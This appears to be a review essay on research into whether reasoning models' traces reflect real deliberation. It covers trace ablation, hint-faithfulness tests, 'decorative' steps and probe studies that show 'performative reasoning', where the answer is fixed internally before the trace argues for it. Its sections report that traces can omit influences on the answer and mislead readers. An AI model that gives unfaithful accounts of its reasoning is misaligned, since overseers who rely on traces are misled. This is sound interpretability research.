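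Models from shortly before GPT-5.5 still collapsed on similar tests. Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, three of them from the Apple study. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain size. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports GPT-5's results on logic puzzles at four levels of difficulty. On the grid puzzle Tents, GPT-5 solved all five puzzles at the normal level and none of the five at the hard level. On another puzzle, Galaxies, its average output rose from about 9,000 tokens at the lowest level to 21,000 at the next, then fell to 5,400 at the highest, where it solved none. Shojaee and colleagues described the same decline in effort. However, GPT-5 also failed all five easy puzzles of one type but solved all five at the normal level, so some failures may have causes other than difficulty.

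The collapse is not universal. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 stayed nearly perfect on the longest logic proofs in one set, by a measure that counts only some of its attempts. GPT-5.2 declined only a little more, but Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly even on very short proofs.

The best evidence on models after GPT-5.5 comes from Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*. They generated random rules, each made of many terms, that turn a row of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 example rows with their results, and it has to find the next term. It must work out what the known terms contribute to each result, cancel that out, and find the three positions that explain what remains. There are 220 possibilities,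 so guessing would succeed less than once in 200 attempts.

The rules are random, so no model can have memorised them. The method stays the same as the number of known terms grows, but the calculation gets longer. With 255 known terms, roughly half matter for each row, so a solver that goes through them one at a time must do about 4,000 small checks.

| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol without tools | Claude Opus 4.8 without tools | GPT-5.6 Sol with tools | Claude Opus 4.8 with tools |
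|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Models newer than GPT-5.5 can still collapse when they have to do a long calculation in text. Bubeck could still be right about Apple's own puzzles, which Koplow and colleagues did not use. With tools, the models wrote programs that solved a newly invented task, which counts against the idea that they did not know what to do. Those programs are better evidence of working out a method than a textbook program for the Tower of Hanoi. The failures without tools seem to come from difficulty carrying out the method.

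### Problems with no answer to recall

A model cannot recall a solution that nobody has found before. According to Quanta Magazine, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem in one attempt in May 2026. The problem concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) noted that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported followed in November.

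These results rule out recall of the answer. They also make it much less plausible that models solve hard problems by matching a question's wording to a familiar reply, since no familiar reply would have been correct.

A model could still have recalled all the techniques and combined them in a new way. Subbarao Kambhampati, who considers the models closer to pattern matching than to reasoning, speaks of "stitching together" a plausible result that somebody can then verify. But mathematicians also combine known techniques, and choosing the ones that fit a problem can itself be deliberation. Defenders of the stitching explanation would have to say what a model could not do by stitching before it could compete with deliberation as an explanation.

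Another possibility is that the system generates many candidates and something outside the model picks out the good one. If each attempt has a chance $q$ of success and a checker recognises every correct solution, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is:

$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 5,000. Live Science described a large search of this sort in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), reporting that about 10,000 OpenAI agents spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, before they solved it. Kambhampati and Mitchell attribute some of the success of today's systems to ordinary software that guides and checks the models' output.

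Outside checking does not explain every case, however. When Quanta Magazine asked whether the proof-checker Lean had helped with the unit distance problem, Bubeck replied that people don't use Lean when they reason. Even with a perfect checker, the model must produce candidates far better than chance, because random text would almost never contain a valid proof.

Solved open problems also come without a record of failed attempts. Unpublished problems with known solutions avoid this, because researchers can count every attempt. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of less than $3 each, which makes a search through thousands of attempts unlikely.

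Several of the model's answers were marked wrong until errors were found in the human solutions. This is particularly strong evidence against recall, because a model that had seen the solutions would have repeated the errors. But the calculations were well defined, so a physicist had already decided what to calculate, and standard techniques may have been enough for many of them. The test also scored only the final answers, so it does not show whether the steps in the traces produced them.

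#### New answers and new kinds of problem

The answer to an open problem in mathematics is new, but the language and many of the methods are familiar. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which even the rules are unfamiliar, and players have to discover them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game based on reflection in which GPT-5.5 mentioned the mirror effect but, instead of acting on it, compared the game with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. In another game, Claude Opus 4.7 settled on a wrong theory and kept acting on it.

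GPT-5.5's comparisons look like approximate retrieval, with the model searching for a known game that fits. But the test setup may have made the models look worse than they are, because a model that loses its theories about a game after each move would struggle however well it could reason. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores by changing two settings, so that the model kept its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condensed it when it grew too long. With these changes, it solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

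### Judging an argument when its answer is right

If models produce good arguments because they can tell valid steps from invalid ones, they should also notice bad steps in other people's arguments. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested this with mathematics solutions that have a right answer but flawed reasoning. They made these from correct solutions by removing a premise from the question, shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step, or replacing the argument with a circular one. Models and people then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

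All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also accurately graded solutions whose reasoning and answer were both right or both wrong. But when the answer was right and the reasoning was wrong, o1 noticed the flaw in 25.2% of the solutions, GPT-5 in 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, in 83.4%. The 195 human participants, who received only grade-school problems, solved them with 80.8% accuracy and noticed the flaws with 74.5% accuracy.

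The gap between solving and judging is therefore much larger for models, although the newest ones have narrowed it. Some of the gap may reflect different standards for what counts as a flaw. Mathematicians often leave out steps they consider obvious, and people did little better than chance when a step was missing. In one circular solution, the student justifies the answer of 20 trucks with an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, and Sun and colleagues object that the model credited the student with an equation the student never wrote. But the solution does mention that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 vehicles, so the grade is generous but not absurd.

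The traces suggest why the models miss flaws. The models often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, then either overlooked the bad step or found an excuse for it. They wrote more tokens when grading the flawed solutions than when solving problems, whereas people spent less time grading than solving.

#### Probes and altered answers

Sun and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input, for each of four open models. Each probe predicted whether a solution's reasoning was valid, and was trained only on solutions that the model had graded correctly. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe was about 89% accurate on other solutions the model had graded correctly, but less than 50% accurate on flawed solutions the model had wrongly accepted.

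Sun and colleagues conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's representation of invalid reasoning. But the model's verdict was correct in every example used to train the probe, so the probe may have learned to predict the verdict instead of the truth. If so, it would almost by definition be wrong about the cases where the model was fooled. A second probe, also trained on fooled cases, avoided this problem but still did little better than chance on them. This suggests that the representation lacked information about the flaw, or at least that a simple classifier could not find it.

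To test whether a correct final answer causes models to accept flawed solutions, the researchers took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and raised the final answer by one. They recorded the model's internal activity at the altered answer and inserted it while the model was reading the original solution. This reversed the verdict in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. So the models accepted many of the flawed solutions only because the answer was right. The reversal does not show that they ignored the steps entirely, because someone who checked every step would also reject an altered answer that no longer followed from the last one.

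These results show that skill at reaching correct answers is separable from skill at recognising valid reasoning. They do not refute the claim that models deliberate, because a model that misses a deleted step in another solution may still use valid steps when it solves a problem itself. Sun and colleagues suspect the gap comes from training that rewards only the final answer, but they did not test this. The gap also affects research on reasoning traces, because many researchers use language models to label them. Yeadon and colleagues found a similar bias when models judged physics solutions.

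## Removing, shortening and corrupting the trace

Researchers test whether a model relies on the steps in its traces by altering a trace and seeing whether and how the answer changes. They remove the trace, cut it short, change the numbers in it or replace it with something irrelevant. If the trace is deliberation, the answer should change in the way the new content predicts.

These experiments bear on three claims that people often run together:

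- **The trace is useful** if the model gets more answers right with it than without it.
- **Its meaning matters** if it helps because of its content, and not just because it is there.
- **It is faithful** if it correctly reports what led the model to its answer.

Deliberation requires the meaning of the trace to affect the answer. Sums on scrap paper help in this way because they are about the problem, whereas doodling can help somebody concentrate on a phone call even if the doodles have nothing to do with the call. A student who copies an answer from a neighbour and then writes out correct sums gives a false account of where the answer came from. Deliberation does not require complete faithfulness, however, because a trace could leave out one influence on the answer while its steps still largely determined it.

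### Answering without a trace

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. To skip the trace, they filled in the thinking section with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", and the model went straight to its solution. On two benchmarks of formal theorem proving, the model did about as well without a trace as with one, using less than a third of the tokens. On the other five benchmarks, which covered mathematics and programming, it generally did worse without a trace when given a single attempt.

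The title overstates the result, because the model still wrote out a step-by-step solution before its final answer. The experiment removed only the part of the trace with the searching, backtracking and checking.

Comparisons from 2026 give mixed results. The table shows percent accuracy on three tasks. In *Sanzaru* (2026), models cooperate in a game about a bomb. In *AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), they sort 1,500 telescope alerts into five classes, such as supernovae and asteroids. In *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026), they judge whether strings of letters are palindromes.

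| Task | Model | Non-thinking | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb game | Qwen-3.8-Flash | 20.4 | 59.7 |
| Telescope alerts | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9 | 60.6 |
| Telescope alerts | GPT-5.4 | 43.7 | 51.1 |
| Telescope alerts | Qwen3.5-35B | 25.5 | 26.7 |
| Telescope alerts | Qwen3.5-4B | 22.3 | 8.4 |
| Palindromes, no examples in the prompt | Qwen3.6-27B | 91.9 | 95.5 |
| Palindromes, four examples in the prompt | Qwen3.6-27B | 95.2 | 88.6 |

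The largest gain in the bomb game, from 8.3% to 50.0% success, came in a harder version where several actions have to stay correct as the bomb changes. This would be expected if the model were deliberating, since a player has to keep updating earlier conclusions. Thinking made little difference in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), where models predicted how particular people had answered a survey. Accuracy changed by at most two percentage points, although thinking took 3 to 21 times as long. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), thinking helped in 12 of 14 comparisons when models had to tell fine-grained emotions apart, but gave mixed results on simpler judgments of sentiment.

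*Post-Reasoning* (2026) similarly summarises an earlier benchmark as showing that traces tend to help with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games, but do little for recalling facts.

Some results do not fit this pattern. *StemBind* (2026) compared ten pairs of thinking and direct runs on abstract visual puzzles, which seem to call for careful work. The thinking runs scored lower on two measures in every pair, even though they used 10 to 25 times as many tokens. When their traces were longer, the models also lost track more often of which parts of a puzzle corresponded. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) used theory-of-mind tests, which ask what a character in a story believes. Reasoning models did better than ordinary models from the same series on one benchmark and worse in every pairing on another.

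Nyandwi and colleagues found reasoning models ahead on four of six benchmarks, but not on LogiQA2, a test of logic. They suggest that thinking can hurt when a task mainly rewards recognising patterns. That may be true of LogiQA2, but anyone can explain away an awkward result by deciding afterwards that the task did not need reasoning. To test the idea, researchers would have to classify tasks before running the models.

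A mode switch is also a crude way to remove a trace. Larni and colleagues point out that it changes the prompt format and the permitted length too, and that some models are trained differently for the two modes. Non-thinking mode doesn't always remove the reasoning. In the telescope task, models in both modes had to write down their evidence and an alternative interpretation before they chose a class, so the 12-point gain for Claude Opus 4.7 was measured against a baseline that already included a short written argument.

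### Unfinished traces and repeated attempts

A model that runs out of tokens partway through its trace may never give an answer. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured how much this matters. With a limit of 512 tokens, the model Qwen3-8B solved 93.1% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K in non-thinking mode and 56.9% in thinking mode. They break down the thinking score like this:

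$$A_{\text{think}}(b) = F(b)\,\alpha_c + (1 - F(b))\,\alpha_t$$

$F(b)$ is the share of traces that finish within $b$ tokens, $\alpha_c$ is the accuracy of those that finish, and $\alpha_t$ is the accuracy of those that do not. At 512 tokens, 37.4% finished and were 99.0% accurate, while the rest were 31.8% accurate, which gives 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8 = 56.9. The low score therefore reflects the token limit more than the quality of the reasoning. The two modes did equally well with 2,048 tokens. Short traces probably belong to easier problems, so thinking mode would probably score below 99.0% across all problems even without a limit.

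The same thing seems to have happened with the telescope alerts. In thinking mode, Qwen3.5-4B gave a usable classification for only 317 of the 1,500 alerts, and about 40% of those were right. In non-thinking mode it classified 1,367, and about 24% were right. Qwen3.5-35B showed a similar difference despite the apparent tie between its two modes: it classified 967 alerts with thinking, of which 41% were right, and 1,485 without, of which 26% were right. The alerts classified in thinking mode may have been the easy ones, so these figures do not prove that thinking helped, but they make it hard to conclude that it did nothing for the smaller models.

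Unfinished traces can also make thinking look better than it is. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested models with a question about how to get to a car wash. Models often recommended walking, even though the car has to get there too. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, thinking mode seemed to reduce this mistake, but 31 of the 35 thinking responses without an answer had run out of tokens. With 4,096 tokens, every trace finished and the advantage disappeared. One trace discussed walking speed, weather and effort, and mentioned that the car might already be near the car wash, but didn't resolve whether it was.

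*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) proposes comparing the two modes only if they produce answers at similar rates. A high token limit doesn't guarantee this. In one comparison, about 9% of thinking responses to AIME problems were cut off even with a limit of 32,768 tokens. *StemBind* does better on this check, since at most 5.4% of responses in any run reached the limit.

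Unequal numbers of attempts cause a different problem. Ma and colleagues tested a model with and without its trace on problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition. When held to about 700 tokens in both conditions, the model scored 51.3% without the trace and 28.9% with it. At around 3,500 tokens, it did better with the trace on a single attempt, but better without it once it had two attempts in each condition and needed only one correct answer.

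Repeated attempts shrink the difference between thinking and non-thinking modes. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time with a trace and 30% of the time without. With eight independent attempts, its chances of at least one success rise to 99.9% and 94%. Giving eight attempts only to the non-thinking mode would make it look much better than a single attempt with a trace. The comparison also assumes that something outside the model can pick out the right answer. A program can do this for formal proofs, but for most questions the model has to choose, and making that choice may be part of what the trace does.

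### Forcing an early answer

If a model works towards its answer in the trace, it should do better the more of the trace it has. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues tested this in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026). They used five open models of 4 to 120 billion parameters and two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. They cut each trace off at successive tenths of its length, gave the model back the part before the cut, and made it choose an option immediately.

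On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 31–42% with no trace to 49–73% with the full trace, depending on the model. The steepest gains came in the last 40% of the trace. So the models did not usually start with the right answer and then justify it, though some studies of internal activity suggest that this does happen. The trace also changed answers from right to wrong on 7–11% of the questions.

The method can produce artifacts. Qwen3-8B became less accurate when it received the last tenth of its trace, because its traces often ended with a formatting command for boxed answers, which pushed it towards option A.

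Ballon and colleagues also gave a stronger model part of a trace that had led a weaker one to a wrong answer. On GPQA Diamond, after the first 80% of such a trace, the stronger model gave the same wrong answer 50–66% of the time if it had to answer at once, and 30–57% of the time if it could continue the trace. Models can therefore follow misleading content and sometimes recover from it, as we would expect if they deliberate. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, though, since two models can independently choose the same wrong option.

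Early answers could also show whether models write long traces where they need them. If they do, the problems with the longest traces should be the ones a model fails without a trace. Ballon and colleagues found that longer traces went with lower accuracy, which suggests that models write more when they are struggling. But they could not control for difficulty, and they measured accuracy with the trace. A direct test would check, problem by problem, whether trace length predicts failure without the trace. Vankov and colleagues did remove the trace, but most of their tasks were so easy that models rarely failed without it.

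### Changing one step at a time

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, estimated the effect of each step separately. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, asked the model for its result right after that step, and measured how much less likely it became to give its original final answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's "true-thinking score" is the average size of the two effects:

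$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{changed}}|\right)$$

Suppose that changing a step lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact, because the model can still rely on the rest of the trace. The same change lowers it from 0.40 to 0.10 when the earlier steps are altered. The step's score is the average of the two drops, (0.02 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.16. Because the score includes the second condition, a correct double-check can get credit even if the model did not strictly need it.

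Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of the steps from Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model. The estimate that 30–60% of reasoning steps have almost no causal effect comes from these results. Some of the decorative steps checked earlier work, but most were intermediate calculations.

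The estimate is probably too high. Because the model has to answer straight after the step, a step that matters only later will score close to zero. For example, an equation on the first line may be essential, but a model forced to answer at that point will probably fail whether or not the equation is right. This may be why later steps tended to get higher scores. A step could also score low because the model detected that the altered number was wrong and ignored it, as a careful reasoner would.

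A pruning test avoids part of this problem. When the researchers deleted the lower-scoring half of the steps and gave the model the rest, it kept most of its accuracy, whereas its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted high-scoring steps. But the high-scoring steps probably include the lines near the end that state the result, which a model can copy without the steps that produced it. Training a model on 300 pruned traces gives better evidence. Its accuracy on held-out problems stayed at 88%, while its average trace fell from 732 to 488 tokens, a reduction of a third (not 66%, as the paper says). So a good deal of the text, though far from all of it, was unnecessary for that model.

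Words of hesitation seem especially unnecessary. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) prevented a 1.5-billion-parameter model from writing words such as "wait", "hmm" and "however". Its accuracy on mathematics problems barely changed, and its responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. Inserting a single "wait" into a trace that had none made the word about 100 times more likely to appear in the next 20 positions, so this model writes "wait" partly because it has already written it. The model may still have checked its work when the words were blocked, since redoing a calculation doesn't require writing "wait".

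### Dots, shuffled words and other problems' traces

If a trace helps because of its meaning, meaningless text of the same length should not help. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 paper from New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. Dots can help because a network does more computation at every token it reads or writes, and later tokens can use the results. William Merrill, a co-author, told the magazine that "there's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense".

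Reasoning models may not use their traces the way a model can use dots. Ballon and colleagues replaced the traces of their five models with other text of the same length. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with having no trace.

| Text the model received | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Its own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
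| A trace from another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |

This is strong evidence against mere verbosity, at least for these models, since length alone achieved almost nothing. A sceptic could say that a full trace often states the answer near the end, so the model only has to copy it. Copying may explain why another question's trace did harm, since that trace would tend to name the wrong option, but it doesn't explain where the right answer came from. The models often could not give the right answer at the start, so something that happened during writing made it available.

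Kambhampati's group reached a very different result by changing the traces used in training. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Their training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, A* continues from the square with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of moves from the start to square $n$, and $h(n)$ is the distance from there to the goal if there were no walls. The trace lists every square the algorithm considers, so a program can check whether a model's trace is a valid run of A*.

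Models trained on 500,000 mazes with solutions but no traces solved 10.0% of new mazes of the same type. Models trained with correct traces solved 79.9%. Models trained with traces swapped in from other mazes solved 83.3%, although none of their traces was valid for the maze in question. On one unfamiliar type of maze, a model trained on swapped traces solved 95.4%, while one trained on correct traces solved 62.1%. Accuracy dipped when only some of the training traces were swapped, so the benefit may have come from a consistent format.

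These experiments show that a trace can be useful without its meaning mattering, but a model that learned from correct traces may still depend on their meaning. Swapped traces contain no information about the maze being solved, so a model trained on them has to find the path some other way. They were still valid searches of similar mazes, which may have taught the model something about mazes in general. To find out whether the model trained on correct traces uses them, researchers would have to corrupt its trace while it solves a maze. Ballon and colleagues did the equivalent with ordinary reasoning models, and accuracy fell sharply.

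Valmeekam and colleagues found that models trained on correct traces sometimes solved a maze after an invalid trace. On the type of maze they had trained on, between 81% and 98% of their correct solutions followed a valid trace. On mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, this fell to 52%. But validity is a strict standard, because one wrong entry invalidates a trace of thousands of tokens. Reinforcement learning had no consistent effect on validity. In one model, it raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1% while the share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In another, both rose.

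### Hints that the trace leaves out

To test faithfulness, researchers need to know something that influenced the answer. They can add a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. They run the model with and without the hint, pick out the cases where it switches to C, and check whether the trace mentions the hint. Some switches happen by chance, because models vary from run to run, so a good study also measures how often the model switches to C without a hint.

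Zhao and colleagues summarise several earlier studies in which models used inserted hints without acknowledging them. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) remark that one such study by a major AI company surprised people only because they had assumed that traces explain answers. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning model, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful traces.

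An unmentioned hint is good evidence that a trace is incomplete, but weaker evidence about whether the steps affect the answer. A model might calculate C but drop a competing answer because of the hint, or it might pick C first and then write steps that lead to it. Researchers could separate these cases by changing a step in the trace while leaving the hint in place. If the answer changes to match the altered step, the steps have some influence on it.

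Incomplete traces are a serious problem in either case for anyone who relies on them to check a model. Kambhampati and colleagues report a user study in which traces, or summaries of them, made people more likely to accept wrong answers. A hospital that asks its doctors to read the traces could make them more likely to trust a wrong diagnosis.

### Retrieval, and the replies to it

Kambhampati's hypothesis of approximate retrieval is an attempt to explain how traces could be useful without being meaningful. He told Quanta Magazine that describing a solution step by step is "a much harder task than just guessing the solution" for a language model, so it would be odd if the model had to do that first. Instead, he thinks the trace fills the model's context with text that makes a good answer a more likely continuation. His group calls this a learned prompt augmentation. For a task $T$, it is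 any added text $PA$ that satisfies

$$P(\text{solved} \mid T + PA) > P(\text{solved} \mid T)$$

People need not be able to read the added text, and it could even consist of vectors that do not correspond to words.

The premise about difficulty is doubtful. Multiplying two six-digit numbers on paper is easier than guessing the product, and this may hold for models too, since they can do only a limited amount of computation per token. The inequality also isn't evidence for retrieval over deliberation, because it only means that the trace is useful, and a correct derivation and a string of dots both satisfy it.

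If the trace works like words that people mumble to jog their memory, the retrieval hypothesis predicts something more distinctive, that the right words should help in almost any order. In Ballon and colleagues' experiment, shuffling the words removed most of the benefit. Defenders of retrieval could reply that the order is part of the cue. But if only relevant steps in a sensible order work as cues, the hypothesis comes close to describing deliberation and needs another prediction to distinguish it.

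Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages of the trace may correspond to reasoning, but they consider this accidental and no basis for trusting an answer. They ask whether the problem and the trace together lead to the answer in some logical way, not whether models reason as people do. Such a logical connection is close to what deliberation requires.

One reply is that the most striking results come from small models or models trained for the experiment. The maze models had about 380 million parameters and were trained only on mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues report similar results from fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model, but fine-tuning also changes what the model has learned to do with a trace. The doubt also applies to larger models. In Zhao and colleagues' study, they generally had fewer decorative steps, but even Kimi-K2.6, with about a trillion parameters, had many.

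De Varda and colleagues also reply that people's accounts of their own thinking are unreliable too, as the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977. Kambhampati and colleagues cite the same work, but apply it to explanations people give afterwards. A trace comes before the answer, and the model reads it while producing that answer. The comparison is a fair reason not to demand perfect faithfulness from models before granting that they deliberate, but it isn't evidence that they do, because unreliable reports don't show what process lies behind them, in people or in models.

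The hardest reply to test is that a trace can help a model carry out a computation without describing it. The dots are the extreme case, but the same could happen in readable text. A model might write "let me check the units" and use the extra tokens to work on something else. Removing the trace would then lower accuracy, while editing its wording would have little effect. The model might still be working through intermediate steps, but they would be in its internal activity, where experiments on the text can't find them.

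## What can be read inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can record its internal activity while it writes a trace. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that the model uses in later computation. If the model works out its answer as it writes, the activations should contain little information about the answer at first and more as the steps accumulate, whereas if it already has the answer, that information should be present before the first step.

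### Probes, steering and ablation

A probe, the kind of simple classifier that Sun and colleagues trained to recognise valid reasoning, can also predict what a model will do. Suppose researchers want to know when a model settles on whether to call a tool, such as a weather service. They run the model on many requests, record the activation $x$ at one point in each run, and note what the model eventually did. They then look for weights $w$ that make this formula predict the outcome:

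$$P(\text{tool}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w^\top x}}$$

If the formula also works on new requests, the activations at that point contain information about the choice.

The model may not use that information, however. Grey hair is a good guide to somebody's age, but dyeing it makes nobody younger. To find out whether the model uses what a probe reads, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens:

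$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha v, \qquad h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

Steering adds a direction $v$, scaled by $\alpha$, to the activation $h$. A common choice of $v$ is the average activation before a tool call minus the average when no tool call follows. Ablation removes the activation's component along a unit vector $d$. If either intervention changes the model's behaviour as predicted, and the same intervention with an unrelated direction does not, the model probably uses the information that the direction represents.

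A probe may predict whether a model will answer wrongly even when steering along the probe's direction doesn't clearly change the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted a false step into reasoning traces from the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 and let the model continue. A probe predicted with 86% accuracy whether the false step would lead to a wrong answer, but steering along a probe's direction had no clear effect in 11,556 continuations. Steering along eight directions at once, at the strongest setting, changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases where the model had followed the false step.

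The researchers' first probe distinguished three reactions to the false step with 99.9% accuracy. When they replaced the keyword-based labels with a language model's judgments, accuracy fell to 75.0%. The keyword-based labels had depended partly on which kind of false step the researchers inserted, and the probe had learned to recognise the kind of step.

### Easy and hard questions in the same model

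The most direct comparison of a model's activations with its trace comes from Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*. They studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions with four options: MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, where questions usually take several steps. At many points in each trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer, right or wrong, in three ways:

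- **A probe** used the activations up to that point.
- **A forced answer** came from cutting the trace short, as Ballon and colleagues did.
- **A reader**, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, inferred the answer from the text so far. It could reply "N/A" if the text did not yet favour an option.

An ordinary probe, which uses one token at a time, reached only 32% accuracy for R1 on MMLU. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each earlier token, reached 88%. The same kind of probe trained on random labels reached 28%, about the same as guessing, so the 88% did not come simply from the probe computing the answers itself.

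On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the beginning, long before the reader could tell which option the model would choose. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability of over 90% before the trace began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction hardly changed. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

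On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started much lower and improved together. The table shows the difference in rate of improvement between the reader and each other method. A value near zero means the answer became readable in the activations at about the same rate as in the text.

| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
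| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is clear for R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS. Even on the hard questions, R1's answers were partly readable at the start, when the probe or the forced answer matched the final answer about 60% of the time, whereas two independent guesses would match 44% of the time. The researchers trained the probe on MMLU and applied it to GPQA-Diamond without retraining, which could make answers there look less readable than they were. But forcing an answer requires no training, and it gave the same pattern.

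"Performative" is a loaded word for the MMLU traces, because the prompt included an instruction to analyse each question step by step. Someone who knows an answer immediately will still write out the working if the exam requires it.

#### Discriminant evidence within one model

Desai and colleagues compared benchmark scores and found nothing to separate reasoning from knowledge. Boppana and colleagues measured the process and found that the answer became readable inside the model earlier on easy questions than on hard ones. They changed only the questions and kept the model, question format and method of measurement the same. If the traces were mere verbosity, the answer should be as readable at the start of a hard question as at the start of an easy one. If the model were recalling a stored answer, the answer should be readable early on both. If the model were deliberating, the answer should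 become readable later on hard questions, as they found.

However, GPQA-Diamond questions are harder than MMLU questions and also depend more on working through steps. An obscure fact might also become readable late if the model has to write a lot of related text before it can retrieve the fact. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of steps, researchers would need obscure pure recall questions and easy problems with several steps.

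Smaller versions of R1 answered the same MMLU questions, which provides a partial check. Their answers were generally less readable at the start the smaller the model was, though the versions with 7 to 32 billion parameters were similar. This fits Nwadike and colleagues' point that one model may have to search for an answer that another already has. Jia and Mu's experiment is also consistent with this. A false number led Gemma 2 to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on grade-school problems and 64.5% on harder multi-step arithmetic, so the model depended more on its written steps when the problem was hard for it.

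When the final answer emerges in a trace depends on the model as well as the problem's difficulty. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made three open models answer after every sentence of their traces, leaving out problems that the models could solve without a trace. The final answer usually became dominant in a single jump. This happened after 13–23% of the trace for one Gemma model and after 43–68% for GPT-OSS-20B. The timing depended more on the model than on the task. The gradual rise that Boppana and colleagues found on GPQA-Diamond may therefore be an average of many sudden jumps at different points.

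A sudden jump is compatible with deliberation, because a long calculation has no result until near the end. Before the jump, the models in Scalena and colleagues' study often favoured other answers with some confidence. Different traces for the same mathematics problem tended to pass through the same provisional answers, which suggests that these answers came from the problem rather than random noise. Probes could also distinguish provisional answers from final ones, and this largely held on tasks they had not been trained on.

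#### Doubt, backtracking and stopping early

Boppana and colleagues also asked whether phrases such as "wait" accompany real changes in the activations. In one trace, R1 had to give the output of a line of code in Python 3. The probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer rose to 90%. R1 then wrote that the versions differ, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point.

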